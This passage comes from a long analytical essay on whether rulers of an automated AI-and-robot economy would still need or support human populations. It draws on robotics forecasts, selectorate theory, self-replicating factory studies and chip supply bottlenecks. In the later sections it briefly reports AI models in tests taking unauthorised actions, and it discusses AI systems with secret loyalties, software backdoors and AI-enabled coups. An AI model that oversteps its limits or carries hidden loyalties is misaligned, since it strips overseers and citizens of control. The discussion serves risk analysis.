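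Lee's thought experiment removes every expert on the same day, which is harsher than anything a ruler would have to face. She could keep her chip engineers until their replacements were trained, and let the machines fail and learn while the engineers were there to step in. Tacit knowledge is therefore more a cause of delay than a permanent obstacle, although the delay could be long if the engineers realised what would happen to them afterwards and withheld some of what they knew.

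### Ten years or fifty?

Cotra and Lee agree about much of what robots can do today. They disagree mainly about how much AI will change the pace of progress.

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra expects AI research to reach adequacy, when AI systems can just about do it alone, within the next couple of years. She thinks parity could follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems would need far less data to learn a new skill, including how to operate a robot or run a mine. The main task left would be building enough machines and putting AI in charge of them. She also writes that regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks probably won't delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. If all this is right, the slow spread of sidewalk robots is weak evidence of what will happen next, because people engineered those robots.

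Her forecast also covers more than humanoids. She thinks very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that can copy themselves, and that it is hard to show this is very unlikely. Lee doesn't rule it out but thinks the technology could take decades to develop. Neither of them bases a date on a model, and Lee calls his a strong intuition.

Brooks is closer to Lee. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he says that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared to human hands beyond 2036. Cotra's ten years end in early 2036, so they can both be right only if robots manage with poor hands or AI finds a way to do without robot hands. In mid-2026 Brooks still expected dexterous hands to become generally available no earlier than 2030, and hoped for 2040 at the latest. He is cautious partly because, as he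 writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, new research ideas usually take ten to twenty years to produce a solid laboratory demonstration. Cotra could reply that people did that research and that AI researchers will be quicker.

Some people in the industry expect much faster progress. Alex Gajewski, who co-founded the robotics company Pantograph, thinks a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years. But assembling a robot from finished parts is much easier than making the parts, let alone the equipment that makes its chips.

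Cotra and Lee both say they would watch how good robot hands become and how many humanoids companies make, and Lee adds cost and ease of repair. He would take a rapid rise in the number of humanoids as a sign that he was wrong, even if the robots weren't very good. The average humanoid from Unitree, a large Chinese maker, cost 72 per cent less in 2025 than in 2023, and Wang (2026) reports in *Robot hands get cheaper, but factories still want proof* that competition among Chinese suppliers is making hands cheaper too. But the makers have yet to prove that the hands can do industrial work reliably at a competitive cost. More than 60 per cent of robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research, according to the research firm Counterpoint. A rise in numbers would be stronger evidence against Lee's view if most of the new robots had gone to factories.

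### Workers with earpieces

Cotra also proposes a weaker milestone than self-sufficient AI, in which people would wear head-mounted cameras and earpieces and an AI would tell them what to do. The AI would have all the expertise, so the people would need no special training. Lee agrees this could be possible a decade or more before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

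Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people would be needed to do the work that robots couldn't. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the physical work and finds it plausible that only thousands of people would have to fill the gaps. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the gaps are in so many different places, though he says he doesn't know the exact number. They may be picturing different economies, since Cotra is asking what it would take to sustain a reasonably large population of AI systems, while Lee has in mind a modern civilisation with all its products. Cotra guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she wants somebody to map the whole supply chain and count them.

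Forethought treats AI-directed human labour as the first stage of rapid industrial growth, before fully automated factories. It roughly estimates that this stage could raise physical output about tenfold without better robots. Better instructions might double what each worker produces, and better-run organisations might triple output. The workforce might also double as people who had lost office jobs moved into manual work.

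If an AI could guide untrained workers through skilled jobs, a ruler could still need people but have less need to educate them. Instead of waiting twenty years for an electrician to grow up and train, a ruler could send a healthy teenager into a crawl space and have an AI tell her which wire to cut. The teenager would still need food, medical care and a family to raise her, but the ruler would have much less reason to pay for her schooling, and almost none to pay for universities. The clerks, engineers and managers who now do the thinking would lose their value to the ruler first, while people who could lift and climb would remain useful.

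Instructions from an AI through an earpiece might not replace all of a worker's training. Someone told where to cut would still lack a surgeon's dexterity, and even stripping a wire in the dark takes practice. Some trades would therefore still need years of training, though probably fewer of those years in a classroom.

The workers would also have less bargaining power than electricians have now, because a ruler could quickly replace any one of them. But how well she had to treat them as a group would depend on whether Cotra or Lee was right about how many workers she needed. She could keep a few thousand people in a guarded compound, or pay them so well that none of them wanted to leave. Tens of millions of workers, spread across mines, forests and cable routes, would be much harder to guard, and she would need farms and clinics wherever they worked.

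## The case that people would be supported even if they were not needed

Some critics of Kulveit and colleagues think that if machines eventually take over the last of these jobs, a whole population could live much as retired people do now. Millions of retired people already live for decades on pensions, savings and help from their families, although no employer needs them. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives one of the fullest replies in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes. He agrees that people would lose their wages and that power might become very concentrated, but he doubts that everyone would lose out.

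### Property and votes

Davidson points out that if AI systems do all the work and earn no wages, the income from what they make goes to their owners, who are people. If the law did let AI systems earn wages, he expects competition to push those wages down towards the cost of running the computers, because companies could quickly build more of them. If wages stayed high, governments could tax the AI systems' income at more than 50 per cent and give the money to people. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, adds that such a tax might do less economic damage than a tax on human workers, since AI systems may have no clear sense of leisure and so less reason to cut back their work. It also predicts that people will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI.

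Property protects only people who own some. Davidson himself says a small fraction of people would own enough capital to earn a significant income from it. Suppose one woman has $10,000 in shares and her neighbour has none. If shares doubled in value every 20 months, as output does in Binder's economy when it reinvests half of its output, she would have $320,000 after a little over eight years, provided she had something else to live on. Her neighbour would still have no shares and would need a government willing to tax the owners.

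Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that property rights feel solid in Britain or the United States only because the state enforces them. Davidson asked why this would matter more than it does today. Another participant, answering for Kulveit, said that someone who loses her savings now can still earn a wage, but a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. A population living on dividends would be in the pensioner's position.

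In an online discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett argued that people could trade peacefully with AI systems that didn't share their goals. Ian Turner asked what people would have to offer once machines were better at almost everything. People could offer the land, businesses and investments they already owned, but Turner also doubted that the law would protect people who could no longer use force. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* argues that owning capital would not keep people in control, but it concedes that humanity could live off its investments and that this might be close to the best outcome for people.

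People without shares could use their votes to secure support, as long as those votes still counted. *Democracy Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution* suggests that ordinary citizens have had unusual leverage since industrialisation, partly because factories brought workers together in cities, where they could strike. Rose Hadshar, another Forethought researcher, thinks elections could lose their effect without anyone abolishing them. As Qureshi describes her view, courts, elections and the threat of strikes might all survive on paper while an elite with very powerful AI no longer needed anyone's cooperation.

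A strike by people who do no work would be useless, but they could still vote a government out. A government that loses an election leaves office because officials, judges and soldiers stop taking its orders, whether or not the voters have jobs. If machines replaced those officials and soldiers, an election would remove the government only if the machines also stopped taking its orders.

Kulveit uses the British monarchy to show how a ruler can keep formal power but lose real control. The tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, descends from bodies that collected customs in the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in taxes and could spend the money. It still collects in the king's name, but he now has little say in it, and people might come to own the machine economy in the same nominal way. Another participant objected that English kings lost their power through rebellion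 rather than gradually, with one beheaded and another overthrown. But the royal family still has its palaces, so losing power need not mean losing support, at least when there is only one family to support.

Davidson thinks much of the response can wait, because people would see a gradual loss of influence and could use better AI to deal with it. Irwin and colleagues want their tax on AI use in place first. Their timing seems right, since people can bargain for a legal right more easily while the government still needs their work. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, a response to Drago and Laine, proposes citizens' assemblies and government by people chosen by lot. Drago and Laine also want better institutions, but don't expect them to be stable on their own, so they want to spread technology that keeps people economically useful. This would help during a partial transition, but it is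 hard to think what such technology would be if machines did every job better and more cheaply.

### Rulers who care

Drago and Laine assume that powerful actors look after people because they benefit from it. One reader of an early version of their argument objected that you generally can't pay a legislator $400 to kill somebody who neither votes nor pays taxes. Most people have scruples of this kind, and rulers also have ties to relatives, old friends and home towns. If support were cheap enough, a few rich people with a little concern for others could pay for everyone. Some people already give up meat for the sake of animals, which have no power over them.

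But it is easier to let people go without than to harm them directly. In 2021 the United States expanded its tax credit for parents, which by one estimate kept 3.7 million children out of poverty. Congress then let the expansion lapse, and child poverty rose sharply. Presumably few of the legislators wanted children to go hungry, and the country would one day need those children's work.

A ruler's values can also change, or her successor may have different ones. Kulveit notes that anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, many of whom have hardly any money, influence right-wing American politics and even what Elon Musk thinks. He expects AI systems to have far more influence over culture, and so over what people want. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture, and that anyone who took up harmful ideas would visibly do badly, so others would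 copy people who were flourishing. Such copying might protect a ruler from ideas that were bad for her, but an idea that was bad only for people she didn't need could spread among rulers without making any of them worse off.

One participant in the same debate accepted that, as long as people reproduced slowly, states or very rich individuals could keep humanity alive with a small part of their fortunes. But he expected them to prefer using the resources for something else, such as creating beings they thought worthier than humans.

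### How fast the cost could fall

In Binder's economy, which reinvests half its output and doubles every 20 months, the share of output needed to support everyone could become very small. If the other half at first supports everyone at a fixed standard of food, housing and medical care, the same support takes a quarter of output after 20 months and an eighth after 40. After five doublings, a little over eight years, output is 32 times as large and support takes about 1.6 per cent of it.

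Population growth would make little difference. If the population doubled in 25 years, supporting it would take twice as much output, but output would have doubled 15 times. Living standards could also rise a lot. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, and he thinks this would be possible within a decade or so of full automation.

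Binder expects manufactured goods to become cheap faster than care and other services that people want from a human. Supporting people could still be affordable, because those with no other work could look after one another if the machines supplied their food and housing.

A more serious difficulty is that the cost of supporting people would probably rise before it fell. Binder expects investors to outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers at the start of the boom, which would push up the prices of physical goods. Overall production would take several years to double for the first time. He thinks factories might need more people during this period, so some people who lost desk jobs could find other work. The rest would have no wages while prices rose, and might need support years before it became cheap.

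### When rivals would punish generosity

Even a ruler who wanted to support people might fear rivals who reinvested everything. A state that gave away half its output every year would fall far behind them. But if it kept its people at a fixed standard of living, their support would take a smaller share of output each year as output grew, leaving a larger share to reinvest.

Binder's economy doubles once a year if it reinvests everything and 0.6 times a year if it reinvests half. If growth falls in proportion to the share of output spent on people, an economy that spends a share *s* on them doubles 1 − 0.8*s* times a year. On that assumption, a state that spends half its output on support at first, and whose support costs never change, will have 0.4 + 0.6 × 2^*t* times its original output after *t* years. A rival that spends nothing on people will have 2^*t* times its original output. The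 first state grows as if it had set aside 40 per cent of its original economy for its people and the other 60 per cent grew as fast as the rival's.

The table gives the generous state's output as a percentage of the rival's, if both start at the same size.

| Years | Fixed standard of support | Half of output every year |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 | 70% | 57% |
| 5 | 61% | 25% |
| 10 | 60% | 6% |

With a fixed standard, the generous state ends up about 40 per cent smaller than its rival and then falls no further behind. It could make up the difference by starting nine months earlier. If support took only a tenth of output at first, the gap would settle at 8 per cent.

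So competition would be a much stronger reason to abandon people in some circumstances than in others. If living standards had to rise as fast as output, the share spent on people would never fall, and the generous state would keep falling further behind. Voters who saw how rich the machines' owners had become might well demand such a rise. A war in the first few years would also be dangerous, because most of the gap would open then, and a state with 30 or 40 per cent fewer weapons might lose. Finally, the supply of land wouldn't grow with output. If food took as much land in year ten as in year one, and a rival had covered its own fields with factories, feeding people could remain a serious disadvantage however rich the state became.

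Davidson doubds that rulers would have to compete so hard. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so a few dozen people would have to reach an agreement. He compares their situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating in any one round but both do better over many rounds if they keep cooperating. Truthful AI advisers could warn them where competition was leading and help them reach a deal. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that they would still have to divide the gains from cooperating, and there is no obviously correct way to do so. Some might also knowingly accept a bad bargain, such as a century of wealth and power before AI took over.

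Davidson is mainly asking whether rulers could avoid losing power themselves. They could manage that and still leave everyone else out of the agreement.

### The people a ruler must keep happy

Even entirely selfish rulers have had to reward the people who kept them in power. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow developed a theory about this in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). They call everyone with a formal role in choosing the leader the *selectorate*. In a country with elections, even rigged ones, this may include every adult citizen. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A democratic leader may need around half the voters, while a dictator may need only a few hundred generals, officials and party bosses.

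Selectorate theory assumes that leaders want above all to keep power. They can reward their coalition with private goods, such as cash or mining licences, or provide public goods, such as clean water and fair courts, that benefit everybody. Suppose a leader has $100 million to spend. If her coalition has 100 members, she can give each of them $1 million, and few would prefer a hospital. If it has a million members, each would get $100 and might well prefer the hospital. A leader with a large coalition therefore has a selfish reason to provide public goods.

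The size of the selectorate matters as well. A supporter who helps a challenger take power can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the coalition has 100 members drawn from a selectorate of 10 million, the challenger could easily replace her. She therefore has reason to stay loyal even if the leader pays her only a little more than she would expect to get after a change of power, and the leader can keep the rest.

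How many people the rulers of an automated state would have to support depends on its institutions. Voters don't leave a winning coalition when they lose their jobs, so leaders of an automated democracy would still have to provide for millions of people as long as they needed their votes. A dictator who replaced her officers and tax collectors with machines would need a smaller coalition than before. If she still needed 1,000 people, and each of them insisted that she also provide for 20 relatives and friends, she would be supporting 21,000 people, perhaps in a country of many millions. Oil wealth has also reduced rulers' dependence on taxpayers, with very different results in Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

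The theory also implies that leaders prefer small coalitions. A democratic leader with an automated economy might therefore try to stop needing voters, and whether she succeeded would depend partly on who carried out her orders.

### Soldiers who refuse

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government tried to seize power, and crowds gathered to protect the Russian parliament building in Moscow. The plotters had tanks in the city, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

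Refusing an order doesn't always save people, because a government can still carry it out if enough others obey. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The authorities removed him, other commanders carried out the order, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly more.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that people seizing power have needed many others to cooperate, and that machines could remove this check. They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that somebody has built into them, and a few people in a company or government having sole access to the most capable AI. Any of these could let a small group seize power without that cooperation.

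Robots could refuse orders too, if their makers designed them to. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to follow the law even when a powerful person tells them not to, and want experts to check them for secret loyalties. But this protection would work differently from a soldier's conscience. In Moscow, many officers had to decide for themselves. If the Alpha unit had consisted of robots running identical software, they might all have refused or all have attacked, and whoever controlled the next software update could have changed their response.

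### Whom would the machines obey?

A ruler with a robot army would still depend on the people who built it, since they could leave a backdoor in the software or withhold updates until she agreed to their terms. In selectorate theory, these people would be part of her winning coalition, and she would have to pay them well if she couldn't easily replace them. That wouldn't do much for everyone else unless the builders used their leverage to ask for public goods such as hospitals instead of larger houses for themselves.

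The ruler could try to replace the engineers with AI too, but then she would have to trust the AI. In tests, AI models sometimes do things nobody authorised. These actions are far less serious than overthrowing a government, and developers can correct some of these faults before they release a model. But as long as models sometimes overstep their limits, a ruler can't assume that armed machines will do what she wants.

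Self-sufficient AI, as Cotra defines it, could keep running after all humans were gone, so it would not need a ruler either. But Davidson thinks the people at the top would probably keep their power if AI systems were aligned, meaning that the systems reliably did what those people intended. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

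Kulveit thinks it matters more whom the systems serve. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the institution, as presidents and chief executives often do already. The institution could then carry on with no human having much real power. If the systems served the president personally instead, the country would have changed from a republic to a dictatorship. Kulveit expects citizens and the rest of the state to fight such a change. Their chances of winning would depend on how many soldiers were still human.

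A ruler who wasn't sure her robots would keep obeying her would have a selfish reason to support some people even if she didn't need their labour. She could leave human workers in control of the power stations, so that they could cut off the robots' electricity if the robots disobeyed. She might need only a few thousand people for this, so it would do little for the rest of the population. But these workers could also refuse to let her use her robot army.

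## Whether machines could make every part of themselves

The ruler could choose to keep human workers at the power stations as a safeguard, but she would have to keep people if her machines depended on a part that only people could make. Whether they do depends on their *closure*, which is the share of the things needed to copy a manufacturing system that the system can supply itself. A system with full closure still has to dig ore and collect sunlight, but it needs nothing made by anyone else.

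### Mass, parts and information

Suppose a network of factories builds a robot that weighs 50 kilograms and has 400 kinds of part. The network can make all of them except 60 kinds of electronic component, which together weigh 500 grams. The robot can't move without these components. The network's closure is 99 per cent by mass but only 85 per cent by kinds of part.

Closure by information depends on who supplies the designs, the software and the decisions, and it is hard to express as a percentage. A factory might make every one of its parts and still take instructions from an AI that a foreign company runs. The factory would have full closure by mass and by parts, yet the company could stop it by cutting the connection.

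The count must also include parts outside the robot. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a self-copying factory must make every part of itself and all the tools needed to make those parts. Quantity and speed matter too. A factory that needs 10,000 bearings for its copy but can make only 100 a week will take almost two years to copy itself.

### From von Neumann to the Moon

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the first electronic computers, was the first to work seriously on machines that copy themselves. One objection was that such a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using its description twice. It follows the instructions on a memory tape to build a second machine, then copies the tape into the new machine without interpreting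 it.

He imagined this machine in a sea of spare parts, picking them up one at a time and keeping the ones it needed. He later worked out a more rigorous version on an endless grid of squares, each in one of 29 states, and proved that a pattern on the grid could reproduce itself. So self-copying machines are logically possible. But the machine in the sea doesn't have to make its parts, which are already quite complicated. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, point out that if a robot only had to put a fuse into an otherwise finished robot, copying itself would be trivial.

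Their volume describes a 1980 NASA summer study that designed a factory to supply its own parts. A rocket would land a 100-tonne "seed" on the Moon. Mining robots would dig up soil, a chemical plant would separate it into useful materials, and other machines would cast parts and assemble them under a roof of solar cells. After a year of setup, the factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy of itself.

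The team chose the mass and the one-year copying time as trial values. A hundred tonnes was roughly what four Apollo missions could have carried. The team's estimates for the separate components added up to a mass of between 63 and 146 tonnes and a power requirement of between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts. The study therefore shows only that the team found one-year copying plausible enough to design around, not that a factory could achieve it.

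Freitas and Gilbreath also report that 90 to 96 per cent closure looked attainable, but this range comes from earlier studies of space factories that would not have copied themselves. The remaining 4 to 10 per cent, which they call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth. Their examples are microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

The team's own closure calculation was about chemical elements. For each element *n* it worked out how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory would have to process per kilogram of finished machinery:

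*R*ₙ = *O*ₙ / (*E*ₙ × *I*ₙ)

Here *O*ₙ is the element's share of the finished machinery, *I*ₙ is its share of the soil, and *E*ₙ is the fraction that the chemical plant recovers, which the team assumed was 93 per cent. If aluminium makes up 10 per cent of the machinery and copper 1 per cent, each kilogram of machinery would need 1.6 kilograms of lunar soil for its aluminium, because the soil is 6.8 per cent aluminium. It would need about 750 kilograms for its copper, because the soil has only 14.4 parts per million of copper.

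The team tried three mixes of elements for the machinery, and with each the factory reached 90 per cent closure after processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of output. The soil needed for the last 10 per cent depended heavily on the mix. One with 84 elements, based on American industry, needed 2,984 kilograms, while the team's own 18-element design needed 45, partly because it avoided rare materials. For instance, the factory would make its wire from aluminium and insulate it with spun basalt.

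These percentages show how a high figure for closure by mass can mislead. If the factory processed only ten kilograms of soil per kilogram of machinery, machinery that should be 1 per cent copper could still be about 99 per cent complete by mass with almost no copper in it. Even with the right elements, the parts would still have to be made. Lunar soil is about a fifth silicon, but turning it into chips would require building a chip factory.

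Adding a machine to make a missing part can also create a need for new parts. If a factory can't make bearings, engineers can add a machine that grinds them, but that machine needs grinding wheels, which require another machine. Freitas and Zachary (1981) explain that the list of parts stops growing only if each kind of part brings in, on average, less than one new kind. Suppose a factory has 1,000 kinds of part, the extra machines that make them bring in 600 new kinds, and the machines for those bring in another 360. If the additions keep shrinking at this rate, the list stops at 2,500.

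On Earth it evidently does stop, because the world's industry already makes all of its own machines, but that industry is enormous and people work throughout it. Freitas and Zachary wrote that nobody knew the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy. The NASA team thought a lunar factory might be uneconomical without a few people living there to deal with unforeseen problems.

### Imports that double with the factory

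A factory that makes 96 per cent of itself by weight still depends on whoever makes the other 4 per cent. Suppose it weighs 100 tonnes and imports 4 tonnes for each copy it makes. If every factory makes one copy a year, one factory will have become 1,024 after ten years. The 1,023 copies will have needed 4,092 tonnes of imports, including 2,048 tonnes in the tenth year alone. Whoever makes the imports has to double production every year to keep up.

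Raising closure helps less than one might expect. The table gives the total imports in tonnes.

| Closure by mass | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 15 doublings |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 96% | 124 | 4,092 | 131,068 |
| 99% | 31 | 1,023 | 32,767 |
| 99.9% | 3 | 102 | 3,277 |

Raising the share of itself that a factory can make from 96 to 99.9 per cent cuts the imports needed for each copy by a factor of 40. But the number of factories keeps doubling, so total imports return to their earlier level after between five and six more doublings.

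This happened on a small scale with RepRap, a 3D printer whose designers gave the plans away so that owners could print parts for more printers. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, estimated that about 4,500 of these machines existed after two and a half years. According to RepRap's website, a printer can make 70 per cent of its own parts. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine*, a thesis on the first version, predicted that the share could reach 94 per cent with three new tool heads, for printing resin, a conductive alloy and a flexible polymer.

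Even then, the printer would probably not make its own motors, cable, heating element or some of its electronics until the far future. Although RepRap could make many of its own parts, each of those 4,500 printers needed such parts from ordinary factories and a person to put it together. Von Neumann's machine, by contrast, could assemble parts but not make them.

On the Moon, imports would be a problem mainly because of their weight. Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues (2016), in *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization*, calculate that if lunar industry kept growing exponentially, even lightweight computer chips would become too expensive to launch within a few decades. They therefore propose starting with an industry that makes far from all of its own parts and working towards one that makes them all.

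The plan by Metzger and colleagues would land about 12 tonnes of equipment over roughly 20 years. People on Earth would operate the first machines remotely and use them to make cruder ones, which Metzger and colleagues compare to the machinery of the 1700s. Each later generation would make more advanced equipment. The fourth would build lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and the fifth would make chips. The smallest version of the plan would end with 156 tonnes of equipment, including 60 humanoid robots. Metzger and colleagues call their assessment very rough, and it leaves out the cost of developing the technology.

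They also drop the requirement that each factory contain everything it needs. A single laboratory could make chips for every site on the Moon. This makes full closure easier for a large network than for a small one. A chip plant weighing 5,000 tonnes could not fit in a 100-tonne seed, but it would be less than 5 per cent of a network of 1,024 such factories. A ruler might therefore need imports only during the early years of growth, provided that her suppliers kept selling to her until she had built the last plant.

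A few thousand tonnes of parts are easy to move on Earth, so their weight matters less to a ruler than how many people it takes to make them and whether anyone could refuse to sell them.

### People in the robot factories

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for the research organisation Epoch AI. Production had been doubling every six months, but from a tiny base.

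The part most likely to run short is the precision reducer, a gearbox that converts the fast spin of a motor into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Denain and Rivière's typical humanoid has six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers and 2 million cycloidal ones a year. Each supply is enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if nobody else bought any. Cameras, bearings and batteries are much more plentiful.

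More factories would solve this. Reducers need to be accurate to within micrometres, which is far less demanding than chipmaking, and making them doesn't require clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think suppliers could increase output ten to thirty times by 2030 if demand suddenly became enormous. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China when money isn't a constraint, and usually two years or more elsewhere, though converting an old American car plant might take only six to ten months.

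By one estimate, making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them. That is a small workforce for so many robots, but it covers only assembly. Making the reducers, motors and chips and mining the metal would take more people.

The estimate, which relies on staffing in car and battery plants, could also be too low for the factories themselves. Agility Robotics, an American company, plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, its 70,000-square-foot humanoid robot factory. At the same number of workers per square foot, factories making 10 million robots a year would need almost 800,000 people, though Denain and Rivière expect larger factories to need fewer workers per square foot.

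But they mostly set aside the possibility of robots building robots and assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run everything. They think capable humanoids would eventually help to assemble more humanoids and build factories faster, but only after people had made many of them. So their figures give some idea of how many people would be needed to start a robot workforce, but much less idea of how many it would need later.

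Robots have helped to make robots for decades. Freitas and Zachary describe a factory that the Japanese company Fanuc announced in 1980, where robots would make other robots "virtually without human intervention". Fanuc called the factory unmanned but planned to have 100 supervisory staff to oversee about $70 million worth of production in the first year. Within five years it expected to have 200 staff overseeing $300 million worth, about twice as much per worker.

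As of April 2026, Denain and Rivière put RoboFab's output at 150 to 500 humanoids a year, against a target of 10,000. Production is growing so quickly that this estimate may already be out of date. They note that robot arms already help to make robots. The output figures don't show which jobs machines have taken over at RoboFab, but a company that expected its humanoids to do nearly all the assembly soon would presumably plan for fewer than 500 staff.

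The NASA team set out a series of milestones for a factory that would copy itself first from finished parts and subassemblies, later from feedstock such as metal bars, and then from raw materials. Gajewski's prediction that a robot will be able to assemble others like itself in less than two years concerns the first milestone. A ruler who wanted to do without workers would need to reach the third in every industry that supplied her robots.

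### The machines that make chips

Robots need many kinds of chip. Fairly simple ones can control a motor, and older factories can make them. The AI that directs a robot runs on much more advanced chips, usually in a data centre. Manufacturers print the finest patterns on these chips using extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which works with light of a very short wavelength.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines. It makes roughly 50 a year according to TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), or about 65 according to *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post on an online forum. The post gives the wait for a machine as 12 to 18 months. TBPN Digest reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC controls about 90 per cent of the most advanced chip production. A new chip factory needs 12 to 18 months of engineering work before enough of its chips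 come out without faults.

An EUV machine contains mirrors, lasers and chips, and ASML buys components from specialised suppliers that can't expand quickly either. In the forum post's scenario, AGI can do all the desk work but has no humanoid robots. It might do the engineers' work 100 to 1,000 times faster, and it could train more repair technicians, who are in short supply today. But this would do little to speed up production of EUV machines.

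Capable robots could eventually do the technicians' work and build lithography equipment too. Metzger and colleagues expect robots to build it on the Moon as easily as people do on Earth, once robots' dexterity, vision and autonomy have improved for another couple of decades. Their model assumes this progress without testing it, and leaves out the unwritten know-how that Lee thinks would take decades to recover.

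In the discussion under the first part of Binder's series, one reader thought that doubling the production of advanced chips every year could be the main obstacle to doubling the rest of an automated economy. Binder replied that chips make up a fairly small part of the equipment such an economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He added that if chip factories took longer to build, the economy could build more of them at a time.

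The reader wasn't persuaded that extra money could expand such a complicated industry so fast, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling instead of the first. Binder conceded that he hadn't investigated this in detail and that a bottleneck could be hidden in one of the larger sectors in his tables. This is a weakness in his method, because a table that shows only how much the electronics sector as a whole has to grow can't show that one product in it comes from a single company.

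Another reader asked whether only the most advanced chips were a problem, since it might be much easier to expand production of older kinds. The answer depends largely on how much computing it takes to replace a worker. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, argued in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026) that the supply of EUV machines would become the ultimate limit on AI by 2030 and might cap the world's AI computing at 200 gigawatts a year.

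If that means enough new chips each year to draw 200 gigawatts, the limit is generous by Binder's figures. He assumes that a server with eight AI chips draws about 12 kilowatts and can replace 130 workers. Two hundred gigawatts would then run nearly 17 million servers, enough to replace about 2 billion workers. But this calculation relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took 1,000 times as much computing, a year's chips would replace only about 2 million workers.

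A ruler would need only enough chips to replace her own workforce. For 20 million workers, Binder's figures imply about 150,000 servers with 1.2 million AI chips, though the robots would need simpler chips as well. She could probably buy that many instead of making them, if someone would sell them. If replacing each worker took 1,000 times as much computing, she would need 150 million servers, nine times as many as the world could make in a year under Patel's limit.

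### Could one state do it alone?

The makers of these parts are spread across several countries. Many of the suppliers for robot bodies are in China, and Denain and Rivière say that they are in the same manufacturing clusters as the assemblers and customers. This helps them improve their products faster than the more scattered Japanese companies that previously dominated reducers. China would still need substitutes for Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories. The Netherlands, which has the lithography machines, would need nearly everything else.

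There may be ways around the missing equipment. Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of Patel's interview, mentions China's efforts to build a chip industry that relies less on foreign suppliers. It also mentions *multi-patterning*, in which a factory uses an older lithography machine several times on the same layer to print finer details. Each chip then takes more steps, so the factory needs more machines to match the output of an EUV plant.

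A ruler could also accept worse chips, much as NASA's designers used aluminium instead of copper. If her chips did a tenth as much computing for the same electricity, her data centres would need ten times the power to do the same work. She might accept that if no foreign government could then cut off her supply, though the handicap would be more serious in a war against a state with better chips. Using worse chips would make her independent of foreign workers only if robots ran the older chip factories too.

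Several states could also jointly produce everything needed to build robots. One could make robot bodies, another lithography equipment and a third chips. If all three had automated their share, none of their populations would need to work, but each ruler would depend on the other two. Any of them could threaten to stop deliveries to gain leverage, so each would have a reason to learn to make the missing parts at home.

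The alternative is to keep buying parts from countries where people still do the work. A ruler with plenty of copper, for example, could have robots mine it and use the proceeds to buy chips, as rentier states buy foreign goods with their oil income. She would depend on chip engineers abroad and on the families, schools and clinics that support them, but their own government would look after them all, and she would only have to pay for the chips. Her need for foreign workers would give her no selfish reason to feed her own people.

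So a ruler could stop needing her own population long before machines could make every part of themselves. But not every ruler could do this at once, because the ruler of the country where the chip engineers live would still need them. That country's government could also refuse to sell chips to a ruler who let her people starve. Whether it did would depend on how much it cared about them, how much it wanted her copper, and whether she could buy chips elsewhere.

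She could prepare for a refusal by stockpiling imports, which would be much easier if she were willing to stop adding factories. If each of the 1,024 factories with 96 per cent closure lasted 20 years, she would have to replace about 51 a year. That would take roughly 205 tonnes of imports a year, compared with 2,048 tonnes in the last year of growth. If she imported that peak amount for one more year and stored it all, she could replace worn-out factories for ten years. She would need more to cover breakdowns, and a rival who kept growing would soon have far more factories.

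## The energy, materials and time a robot economy needs to reproduce itself

A factory that lasts 20 years has to earn its owner at least enough to replace it in that time. A robot economy that only just managed this would sustain itself but have nothing left for the ruler's army, her palace or anyone's food. How much it could spare depends on how quickly machines can make more machines. Economists can estimate this rate from records of what each industry buys, owns and produces.

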